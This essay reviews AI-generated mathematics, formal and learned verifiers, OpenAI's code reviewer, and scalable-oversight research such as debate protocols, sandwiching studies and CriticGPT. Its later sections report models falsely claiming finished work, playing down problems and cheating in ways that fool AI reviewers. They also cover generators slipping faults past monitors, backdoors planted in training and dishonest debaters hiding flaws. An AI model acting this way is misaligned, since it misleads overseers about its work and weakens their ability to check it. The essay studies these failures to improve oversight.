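Human projects have this problem too. Kallel and El Louadi cite Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. The bound on a packing's density inside a ball of radius $r$ was $\pi/\sqrt{18}+c/r$. The intended claim needed one constant $c$ for all packings, but the version in the project let $c$ depend on the packing. The two claims differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant", and the kernel does not check which one was intended.

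The disputed August result is a counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes about when a group can be recovered from an algebra built out of it. The conjecture requires every element of the group except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates, and within a day a critique alleged that OpenAI's groups lack this property. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and others found an apparent mistake in the critique's group theory and signs that a machine had written it. Four weeks later the dispute was still open, and some participants had resorted to asking language models who was right.

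Kallel and El Louadi argue that reading the formal statement can't settle the dispute, because the dispute is about whether the supporting lemmas apply to the groups that OpenAI constructed. But the kernel checks whether the lemmas apply. Kallel and El Louadi also report that the statement includes the required property and defines it in the standard way. If so, and if the kernel worked correctly, the groups have the property. A specialist would still need to check the statement's other definitions, such as the one for the algebra.

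They contrast this with a result from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves, and the result soon entered the literature. The August release had far stronger machine checking, but its metadata list it as "agent-reviewed", so a model reviewed it. Two cases can't show that human readers made the difference, since the May argument may also have been easier to understand.

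The paper goes further and argues that no machine could ever check whether a statement is faithful. A mechanical check would need a formal version of the original question, and somebody would then have to judge whether *that* version was faithful. This shows that no proof can establish faithfulness, but not that only people can judge it. A language model can compare a question in ordinary English with a Lean statement and give a fallible opinion, as a human specialist does. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool for matching the definitions and theorems in a paper to their formal counterparts. But when a model makes this comparison, the system again has a verifier with an unknown error rate.

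### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and that results took about three hours of computing each on average. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to a count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

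Sources disagree about how many of the results have machine-checkable proofs:

- OpenAI's figure was 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).
- Xena puts the share of papers with some Lean code at around 45%, and counts 290 theorems with code. For about 38 of those, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem.
- DeMillo and Lipton give 162 papers, far below the other counts.

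Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things, because a paper's Lean code may cover only part of the paper. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered everything.

The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, as one would expect if formal checking works. This is weak evidence, though, because all three withdrawals resulted from one error and more than half of all the manuscripts had no Lean code. Leech and colleagues count 14 other manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal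 for research at this level.

OpenAI largely left readers to check the manuscripts that had no formal proofs. It warned that some of those results could have problems and promised quick corrections. Constantin reports that one mathematician doubted whether anyone had properly checked all of these manuscripts. DeMillo and Lipton write that expert referees have reportedly begun to screen selected manuscripts, but object that the referees are hand-picked.

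Somebody still needed to check that the formal statements of the results matched the original problems. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed this. According to a Xena post a month later, people had still not checked systematically, although the post gives no reason to expect mismatches. Some results are easy to check. The release includes a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This is one of the most important results in the release, and its formal statement is among the quickest to check because it is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function.

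### Human attention as the limit

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think mathematicians have no duty to read AI-generated proofs posted in bulk. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and simplifying its proof and reusing its ideas. They now argue that AI has made proofs almost effortless to produce, while human attention remains as limited as before. In their view, a company that posts 722 manuscripts is asking mathematicians to work as its unpaid moderators. They would prefer that the company choose one theorem and send someone to explain it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society.

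They object to formal proof partly because trusting a Lean proof means trusting the kernel, the compiler and the operating system, but trusting a published paper means trusting referees, who make mistakes more often. The October release contradicts their prediction that formal provers will always report failure on really interesting theorems. They also complain that a machine-checked proof conveys only a single bit of information, verified or not verified, but that is the information someone choosing among candidates needs from a verifier.

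Their point about attention is stronger, and supporters of AI mathematics accept it. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) assumes that generating and checking proofs will keep getting cheaper, and that attention and shared understanding will become the limiting factors. It adds that libraries maintained by agents grow faster than anyone can read them. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results checked in Lean, but argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that relying on the certificate is still basically an appeal to authority.

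Suppose 20 specialists can each spare ten hours a month, and auditing one formal statement takes 20 hours. Together they can audit ten statements a month, whether models produce ten or a thousand. Once models produce more than ten a month, spending more on generation only lengthens the queue, unless something helps the specialists choose which statements to read.

Generation is already cheap by comparison. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find the ten August solutions would cost roughly $2,000. This appears to be the total for all ten, though Kallel and El Louadi take it as a limit for each problem. On either reading, a few days of a specialist's time could easily cost as much as finding a solution.

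One reply to DeMillo and Lipton is that AI can do some of the reviewing. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a test of this in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Gehrunger and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, where mathematicians post work before it is refereed. The model then searched for explicit counterexamples to them. After a further check of each counterexample, the researchers sorted the papers by severity.

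| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but the intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |

Searching for counterexamples is a good use of an AI reviewer because an author can usually check a counterexample without trusting the model. However, the search can't detect a faulty proof of a true theorem, so a paper with no counterexample may still contain errors.

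The second row of the table shows that loose statements are common in ordinary mathematics too. In more than a quarter of the older papers, the worst problem was a theorem that was false as written, although a reader could tell what the author meant. Human readers make that correction without thinking, but Lean checks the statement exactly as written.

Gehrunger thinks errors most likely fell because authors had started checking their drafts with AI before posting them. He also suggests that more of the recent work is partly AI-generated, and that errors in such work may be harder for a model to spot, much as Zhou and colleagues' verifiers had trouble detecting wrong answers from strong generators. The fall in major errors rests on only two papers out of 137, so two more would have doubled the rate. The fall in papers with any counterexample, from 64% to 39%, is much better supported.

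### A learned verifier for ordinary proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs in prose. A system that works with prose does not have to translate questions into Lean, but it needs a verifier that can assess written proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a generator trained against such a verifier. The researchers first trained a language model to grade proofs, using examples that human experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A grader can give the right score while listing faults that do not exist, so they also trained a model to check whether the faults were real.

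Training rewarded the generator for proofs that the verifier scored highly and for accurately assessing its own proofs. Without the second reward, it tended to rate its proofs correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to detect. The team therefore ran many independent checks on each new proof and used the results to train the verifier further. This further training addresses the drift in error rates that Iyengar measured.

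At its highest-compute setting, the system checked each candidate proof 64 times. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult competition for North American undergraduates. These results are impressive for a verifier that works on prose, but 64 favourable verdicts from one model are weaker evidence than a Lean certificate, because the model can miss the same convincing mistake every time.

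### Porting a program and writing a new one

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do. When a program is ported, meaning rewritten in another programming language without changing its behaviour, the old version partly fills this gap because it shows how the new one should behave. The old version's tests can serve as a verifier, and tests that run the program from outside and compare its output don't depend on the language it is written in. For behaviour the tests don't cover, an engineer can give both versions the same input and check whether their outputs match.

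Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, ported Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and it had about 535,000 lines of Zig code. No engineer could carefully review that much code in 11 days, so a project like this is practical only if most of the verification is automatic.

A port shows what agents can do when people have already spent years building the verifier by writing tests and fixing bugs. It is much weaker evidence of how well agents can build new features. The old tests can confirm that a new feature hasn't broken anything they cover, but not that it does what its users wanted, and there is no earlier version to compare it with. Even in a port, an incorrect program can pass the old tests.

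### OpenAI's code reviewer

New code therefore needs review, and AI writes it faster than people can read it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. It reads pull requests (proposed changes to a program) and comments on possible faults. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as all of the company's own.

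Earlier automatic reviewers mostly gave a model only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. That is fast, but it can miss faults that a change causes in a distant file. OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole codebase and run the code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

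The team deliberately let the reviewer miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms. Their reasoning is that developers stop reading a reviewer that wastes their time. Suppose a comment is right with probability $q$. A correct comment saves $B$ minutes of later work, looking into any comment takes $V$ minutes, and a wrong comment costs a further $F$ minutes in disruption and lost trust. The expected benefit is

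$$qB - V - (1-q)F,$$

which is positive when $q$ is greater than $(V+F)/(B+F)$. If $V$ is 5 and $F$ is 10, a comment about a fault that would take an hour to fix later is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance of being right. A comment about a slip that would cost only six minutes needs a 94% chance. The best reviewer for this purpose speaks up about serious faults even when it is unsure, and leaves most small ones alone.

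When a reviewer misses a fault, it accepts a wrong candidate, so the team's choice raises the false-positive rate. This is reasonable here because a person reads each comment and each rejected change took real work to produce, but it would be a bad choice in a system that selects among thousands of candidates, where false positives limit the precision it can reach. Trębacz and colleagues make the opposite choice for the automatic checks they use in training, where a false alarm only reduces the model's reward. They keep the two verifiers separate, partly because a generator trained too hard against the reviewer might learn overcautious or stylized habits that make its code harder to review.

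They also measured how much computing the reviewer needs. Writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while finding a fault in a finished one usually takes a few targeted guesses and tests. The reviewer found a large share of the serious faults in a test set with a small fraction of the tokens the generator used, though they give no exact ratio. More tokens mainly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. In this setting, checking a candidate can therefore take much less computing than generating a new one, unlike in Singhi and colleagues' experiments.

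The test set makes this look somewhat easier than it is because it included only faults that an earlier version of the reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, leaving out everything that version had missed. Reducing the token budget also lowered the reviewer's performance more on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

### What developers did with the comments

Across OpenAI's own work, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Among developers who reacted positively or negatively to a comment, more than 80% reacted positively.

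These figures show that developers found the reviewer useful enough to act on, even though they could ignore it. The figures are at best a rough guide to its accuracy. An author may make a harmless change just to satisfy the reviewer, especially when Codex can make it for them, or may leave a real fault unfixed because it is minor. The people who mark comments may also not be typical.

Trębacz and colleagues compare the response rates for Codex's code and human code to see whether the generator has learned to get faults past its own reviewer. They conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But the response rate is calculated only from comments the reviewer made, and a generator that had learned to get faults past the reviewer would produce faulty code that drew no comment. The generator and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so they may well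 overlook the same faults, as Lu and colleagues' results would suggest. Such faults would be in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that got no comment, and finding them would require a separate check of a random sample.

The team also saw fewer accepted changes that later needed a bug fix, and they take this as a sign that the reviewer reduces the number of faults that escape. They don't describe a control group. Over the same period the coding models improved, and developers may have changed what they asked the models to do or how carefully they read the results. Any of these could have reduced later bug fixes without help from the reviewer. A reviewer could even make things worse while the number of bug fixes falls, if people trust it and read less carefully. Trębacz and colleagues take this risk seriously.

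A randomized trial could separate these effects. The reviewer would examine every pull request but show its comments on only half of them, chosen at random, and the company would count the bug fixes each half needed over the following months. Engineers could also check how many of the faults described in the hidden comments later caused trouble. The trial would need a third group to show whether the reviewer is worth the computing it uses. In that group, the same amount of computing would go to extra attempts at the change or to more tests.

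## The case for supervising AI by checking its work

OpenAI's code reviewer helps programmers judge code they could have written themselves. A more ambitious plan is for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not have produced. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued for this plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022).

### Leike's argument

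The argument has four steps:

1. Evaluating a piece of work is easier than producing it.
2. AI assistants make evaluation easier still. Pointing out a flaw is a smaller job than the work it criticizes, so people can check the assistant more easily than they can check the original work, if necessary with help from another assistant.
3. People can therefore train and direct systems that do work they couldn't do themselves.
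4. That work includes alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. A system that is good at it can help align its successors, so people don't have to solve the whole problem on their own.

Leike calls the method in the second and third steps recursive reward modelling. He expects it to work for long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but doesn't expect it to keep working on ever harder tasks.

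Leike supports the first step with P ≠ NP and many everyday cases. Spectators can see who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, where writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. Separate committees still agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

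That figure needs correcting for chance, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Committees can also agree because they share a prejudice. Leike claims only that it is easier to judge whether a paper belongs at NeurIPS than to write one that gets in, and leaves open whether such papers advance science.

He adds that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, human researchers would struggle too, because someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. This shows how much everyone already relies on the first step, but it isn't evidence that it is true.

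### A weak claim and a strong one

In discussions with critics, Leike has distinguished two versions of the first step. The strong version is that people can always tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Ordinary human feedback would then be enough to train an automated researcher, but Leike thinks the strong version is probably false. The weak version is that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them, and he is fairly optimistic about that.

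He also points out that rejecting good proposals is easier to make up for than accepting bad ones. Reviewers who accept only one good proposal in ten, and no bad ones, need ten times as many proposals, which more compute can supply. More compute can't make up for accepting bad proposals, because extra proposals don't raise the share of accepted ones that are good. If only one proposal in a hundred is good, reviewers who accept even 10% of the bad ones will accept mostly bad work.

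Those reviewers may still be far better at judging proposals than at writing them, so the weak claim can be true even when most of the accepted work is bad. For the plan to succeed, the false-positive rate must also be very low compared with the share of proposals that are sound.

### Flaws that nobody looks for

Wentworth is much less optimistic about delegation. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he predicts that in-depth research on a random household object would usually reveal flaws that would have been worth the owner's money to fix. Buyers don't know to look for these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. For example, a desk and chair might hold the user's neck at an awkward angle. The user adjusts without thinking, and when the neck starts to hurt much later, the cause isn't obvious. Wentworth expects alignment research done by AI to go wrong in the same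 way, because the people who commission it won't know what to pay attention to.

He presents this as the main disagreement with Christiano, who he says thinks checking is generally easy. Several commenters doubt that Christiano believes this, and Christiano didn't join the discussion.

The most common reply is that checking work can be hard and still be easier than producing it. A refrigerator's hidden flaws count against Leike's first step only if finding them is harder than building a better refrigerator. One commenter says they can tell that a pepper grinder grinds pepper but have no idea how to make one.

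Wentworth answers that a single unverifiable property is enough to block the plan if people's survival depends on it. His candidates include whether an AI system is strategically deceiving people and whether its concept of "human" will still match ours in new situations. A critic responds that deception takes many forms, some of which people can detect. If a training process produces the simpler forms, developers can stop and change it before they face the harder ones.

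Both sides can be largely right. A buyer who misses some flaws is still better off buying a chair than making one, and can replace it if it turns out badly. The same reasoning supports delegating work to AI when mistakes are easy to correct. It gives much less support when one missed flaw could do irreversible harm, which is the case Wentworth has in mind.

Wentworth also guesses that the engineers often knew about the flaws in their products. If so, a buyer advised by a candid engineer could have avoided many of those flaws. Leike wants AI assistants to give this kind of advice, so it is crucial that they be candid.

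Another reply is meant to work even if checking is hard. Suppose people have AI systems twice as capable as themselves and need to align systems four times as capable. If the first systems are aligned, their help improves the odds of aligning the next ones. If they aren't, people have already failed, and further research by humans alone would probably not change much. But this argument leaves out systems that mean no harm and still produce research with mistakes nobody catches.

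### When errors are no longer random

The success formula uses a false-positive rate averaged over one generator's wrong candidates, so the rate may not hold for another generator. Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of the faults that a generator makes by accident, and all the missed faults are of one unusual kind. An adversarial generator that exploits this weakness can get nearly every fault past the same reviewer.

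Leike accepts that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For example, someone who controls only the randomness in a model's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick will miss it in the training code. Reviewers also cannot safely run code that might break out of its test environment. Leike concedes that in such cases rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden fault, which would reverse the first step of the argument.

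Errors can become harder to catch even if the generator isn't deceptive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those they don't. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being checked for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal.

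The mistakes may also be correlated. Suppose that ten papers find no sign of scheming in a new model, and that each had a 50% chance of missing it if it was there. If the papers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten missed it is about one in a thousand. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as one in two. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that a developer may have deployed a dangerous model by then.

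Developers can at least measure how well reviewers find flaws that were hidden on purpose. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) recommends inserting flaws into existing work, or training models to insert flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible, and counting how many the reviewers catch. The result applies only to attackers about as good as those models, and Leike notes that it is hard to make planted flaws look natural.

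He also argues that a monitor should be able to catch an agent of similar ability if developers get the monitor to use all of its knowledge and if detecting bad behaviour is easier than getting away with it. The second condition repeats the first step of his argument for the cases where that step is most likely to fail.

### Debate

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, has a second model look for flaws. One model defends an answer, the other attacks it, and a person decides who won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large code change. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The code's author traces through the function to defend it, and the critic disputes what a library function does at one step. The code's author cites the library's documentation, and the critic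 replies that the installed version is different. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory. A judge who can run a polynomial-time check on one written argument can settle questions in NP. With two opposing debaters of unlimited ability, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

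Debate can settle some questions with far less checking than a written proof would need. Suppose two players each make ten moves in a game, with ten options per move, and the question is whether the first player can force a win. A written proof may have to cover all ten billion sequences of replies by the second player. In a debate, each model plays one side and the judge watches a single game. If both models play perfectly, the result of that game answers the question.

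The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of places in the transcript the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited ability, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could exploit this. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and a debater, Alice, claims that it is prime. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent, Bob, can run a fast statistical test that shows the number isn't prime, so Bob knows at least one of these claims is false. But to show which one, Bob would have to factor the number, which is practically impossible. Bob can guess a range, but Alice then divides it into smaller ranges, and Bob has to guess correctly every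 time.

Alice can run the same test and also knows the argument is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that such arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, so the problem isn't confined to number theory.

Leike replies that this example is easy to supervise, because people can learn how the statistical test works and accept its result as evidence. When a model relies on an intuition it can't support, an assistant can point out the missing evidence and people can discard the work. They would lose some good work, which fits the view that accepting bad work is the worse mistake. But an obfuscated argument may not have an obvious gap. Each of Alice's claims breaks down into steps that a person could check, but there are too many steps to check them all.

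### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen sub-claim until they reach a question a person can answer. Alice's reward grows with the size of Bob's error, but only if Alice has the direction right.

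Suppose Alice's claim requires ten sub-claims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. The overall claim is then false, even though each sub-claim has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for one sub-claim and a person then decides whether it is true, Alice gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. The average gain is zero, so Alice no longer benefits from a flaw that neither debater can find.

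The main theorem shows that Bob can always find estimates good enough to keep Alice's average gain small. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ sub-claims. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims, so each round can use only a few. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier version of the theorem.

The protocol's other drawback is that an honest Alice can lose with a correct argument, because Bob can cast a little doubt on many sub-claims at once. Alice is guaranteed to be able to win only if her argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. An argument that needs all of its $q$ sub-claims to be true has $\rho=q$, so long chains of reasoning are less stable. If Alice can find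 only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. Like Leike's approach, the protocol rejects some good work to avoid accepting bad work.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee with simpler rules. Bob can either challenge one of Alice's sub-claims or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice lists two-thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half of all the papers support it, so at least a quarter of those on Alice's list don't. Bob therefore has at least a 25% chance of catching the lie by checking one at random. If Alice instead lists 50 papers out of 99, one wrong paper could overturn her argument, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. In that case,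 the rules let Bob win by showing that the argument is too sensitive.

If each paper's support depends on 99 further pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 more, there are about 970,000 final questions. Bob, choosing at random, catches a lie with probability at least 1/64 in each debate, so running 300 debates, each ending in one question for a person, catches it about 99% of the time. Each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. This guarantee covers each individual question, whereas the earlier one holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only through questions and answers can do substantially better.

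Both protocols assume that people answer the final questions correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds in alignment research, where a final question might be how much people can learn about a new model from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned one. Experts may disagree about that, and nobody has a good method for combining many such judgements when their errors are correlated. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even honest debaters may not be safe, because they could disclose information they shouldn't while following the rules.

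### Where current models fall short

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that models do worst on the work that is hardest to check. The post draws mainly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic models that newer ones have since replaced. They often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems on long or difficult tasks that no program could easily grade. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded work that looked good to a flawed grader, and doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging anything.

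In one case, a model wrote a set of questions meant to take several steps to answer, but the questions included the answer to an intermediate step. When asked to show some of the data, the model presented a neat sample without mentioning this flaw. It identified the flaw immediately when asked whether it noticed any issues.

This partly supports Leike, because the model could supply the criticism when asked. Separate AI reviewers also helped, but the first model's write-up sometimes convinced them that the model had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when they were told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs in which the model cheated accomplished less but could look better to a reviewer. Greenblatt estimates that reviewers and prompts tailored to two specific problems solved about 80% of one and 50% of the other.

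If this pattern continues, AI will speed up safety research less than it speeds up easily checked work, which includes much of the research that makes models more capable. Greenblatt calls the result "Slopolis", a situation in which very capable models produce poor work that looks good, in fields where even experts struggle to judge it.

The evidence is one person's experience, and Greenblatt says that his use of the models was unusually demanding and that he often couldn't tell whether a failure came from bad motives or lack of ability. In the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI company employee who has called current models "pretty aligned" praised the post but thought it missed some of the good news. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems he described would shrink greatly within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty. The report that Cawley covered,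 in which the newest models cheat far less on complex tasks, fits that prediction. But Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist on work where experts often disagree and no program can help.

Leike is more optimistic than he was in 2022, but agrees that this kind of work is a weak point. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that his team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria for success and made little progress. He thinks automated alignment research can go ahead anyway, because researchers can measure progress in many parts of the field. Anthropic similarly argues for starting with failures that have public benchmarks, such as deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Benchmarks reduce reliance on human judgement, but somebody still has to judge whether a better score means a safer model.

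If models can't judge which research is promising, Leike suggests letting them try many ideas, filtering the results, and then having them replicate the most interesting ones several times. This is best-of-N sampling with research findings as the candidates, so its success depends on the filter. Repeating an experiment helps catch random errors, but it won't expose a mistaken assumption that every copy of the model shares.

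Bowkis and colleagues propose testing whether AI help makes people better at rejecting bad work, using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. Researchers could then use the experts' judgments to measure how much bad work the non-experts accept with and without help.

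## Experiments in which weaker judges check stronger models

Since 2022, researchers have run experiments close to the one that Bowkis and colleagues propose. Most follow a design called sandwiching, which Cotra suggested in 2021. The researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can measure how often the non-experts were right. They could not do this with a model that outperformed every expert, because nobody would know the correct answers.

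How well a result carries over to real supervision depends partly on how much time or compute the judges used and where the wrong answers came from. Researchers can plant errors, collect the ones a model makes naturally, or train a model against a judge, which favours errors the judge misses.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simple version of this kind of experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. For QuALITY, a five-minute limit kept participants from reading the whole story.

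| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The study was small, with 100 questions per condition and five participants per task. The results leave out the best participant in each group because both beat the model without its help, and the design required participants who were weaker than the model when working alone. Removing them made it harder to see cases where assistance fails. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor wouldn't. The assistant's errors arose naturally. The researchers recorded the length of the conversations, about 11 turns per MMLU question, but didn't compare that effort with the gain in accuracy.

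The participants may not have been checking the model's work. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on MMLU questions when they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Someone who knows 30% of the answers, and defers to a model that is right on 60% of the others, scores 72% without detecting any errors. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything its user knows. But people probably had longer conversations about harder questions, which could also explain the pattern.

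### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 and trained to help people find bugs in code. To make the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The team asked them to pick bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. Contractors then ranked critiques of the altered programs, and the team used the rankings to train CriticGPT.

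CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did when they reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, so haste doesn't explain the result. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. Testing only on inserted bugs would therefore have made CriticGPT look better than it was.

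CriticGPT also invented problems much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Contractors who edited its comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews had fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. The team could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and changing how strongly the selection rule favoured length, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training a model.

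The critic also helped people decide which answers to recheck. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in hand, and 24% of these answers had a fault that substantially lowered their rating. A second reviewer without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the critic selected the answers only in the first case, but good selection is valuable when reviewers' time is scarce.

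An experiment in the paper's appendix had a negative result. The researchers sampled ChatGPT many times on hard programming-contest problems until they had both correct programs and convincing wrong ones. Contractors then saw one of each and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Seeing a critique of each program didn't significantly help them. The researchers suspect this was because they had spent far more compute on finding the programs than on critiquing them. If so, a critic that works well on ordinary code can fail when far more compute goes into generating the candidates than into checking them. They didn't test whether giving the critic more compute would have fixed this.

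### Debates about a text the judge can't see

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested a simplified form of debate in which the judge reads the whole transcript. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers to a QuALITY question about a science-fiction story. Only the debaters could read the story, but a tool marked every quotation that matched the text. In the comparison condition, called "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question it.

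| Accuracy, two answer options | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgements, and the whole project took more than a thousand hours of judging. Khan and colleagues limited every transcript to 900 words, so judges had about the same amount to read in debates and consultancies, but they didn't equalize the compute used to write the arguments. Each model wrote 16 versions of an argument and submitted the most persuasive, so a three-round debate took 96 versions and a consultancy took 48. The researchers planted the errors by telling a model which wrong answer to defend.

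As N increased in best-of-N selection for persuasiveness, consultants became better at defending wrong answers, and model judges became less accurate. Gao and colleagues saw the same kind of over-optimization with reward models. In debates, stronger selection made judges more accurate, because both sides improved and the side with the correct answer improved more.

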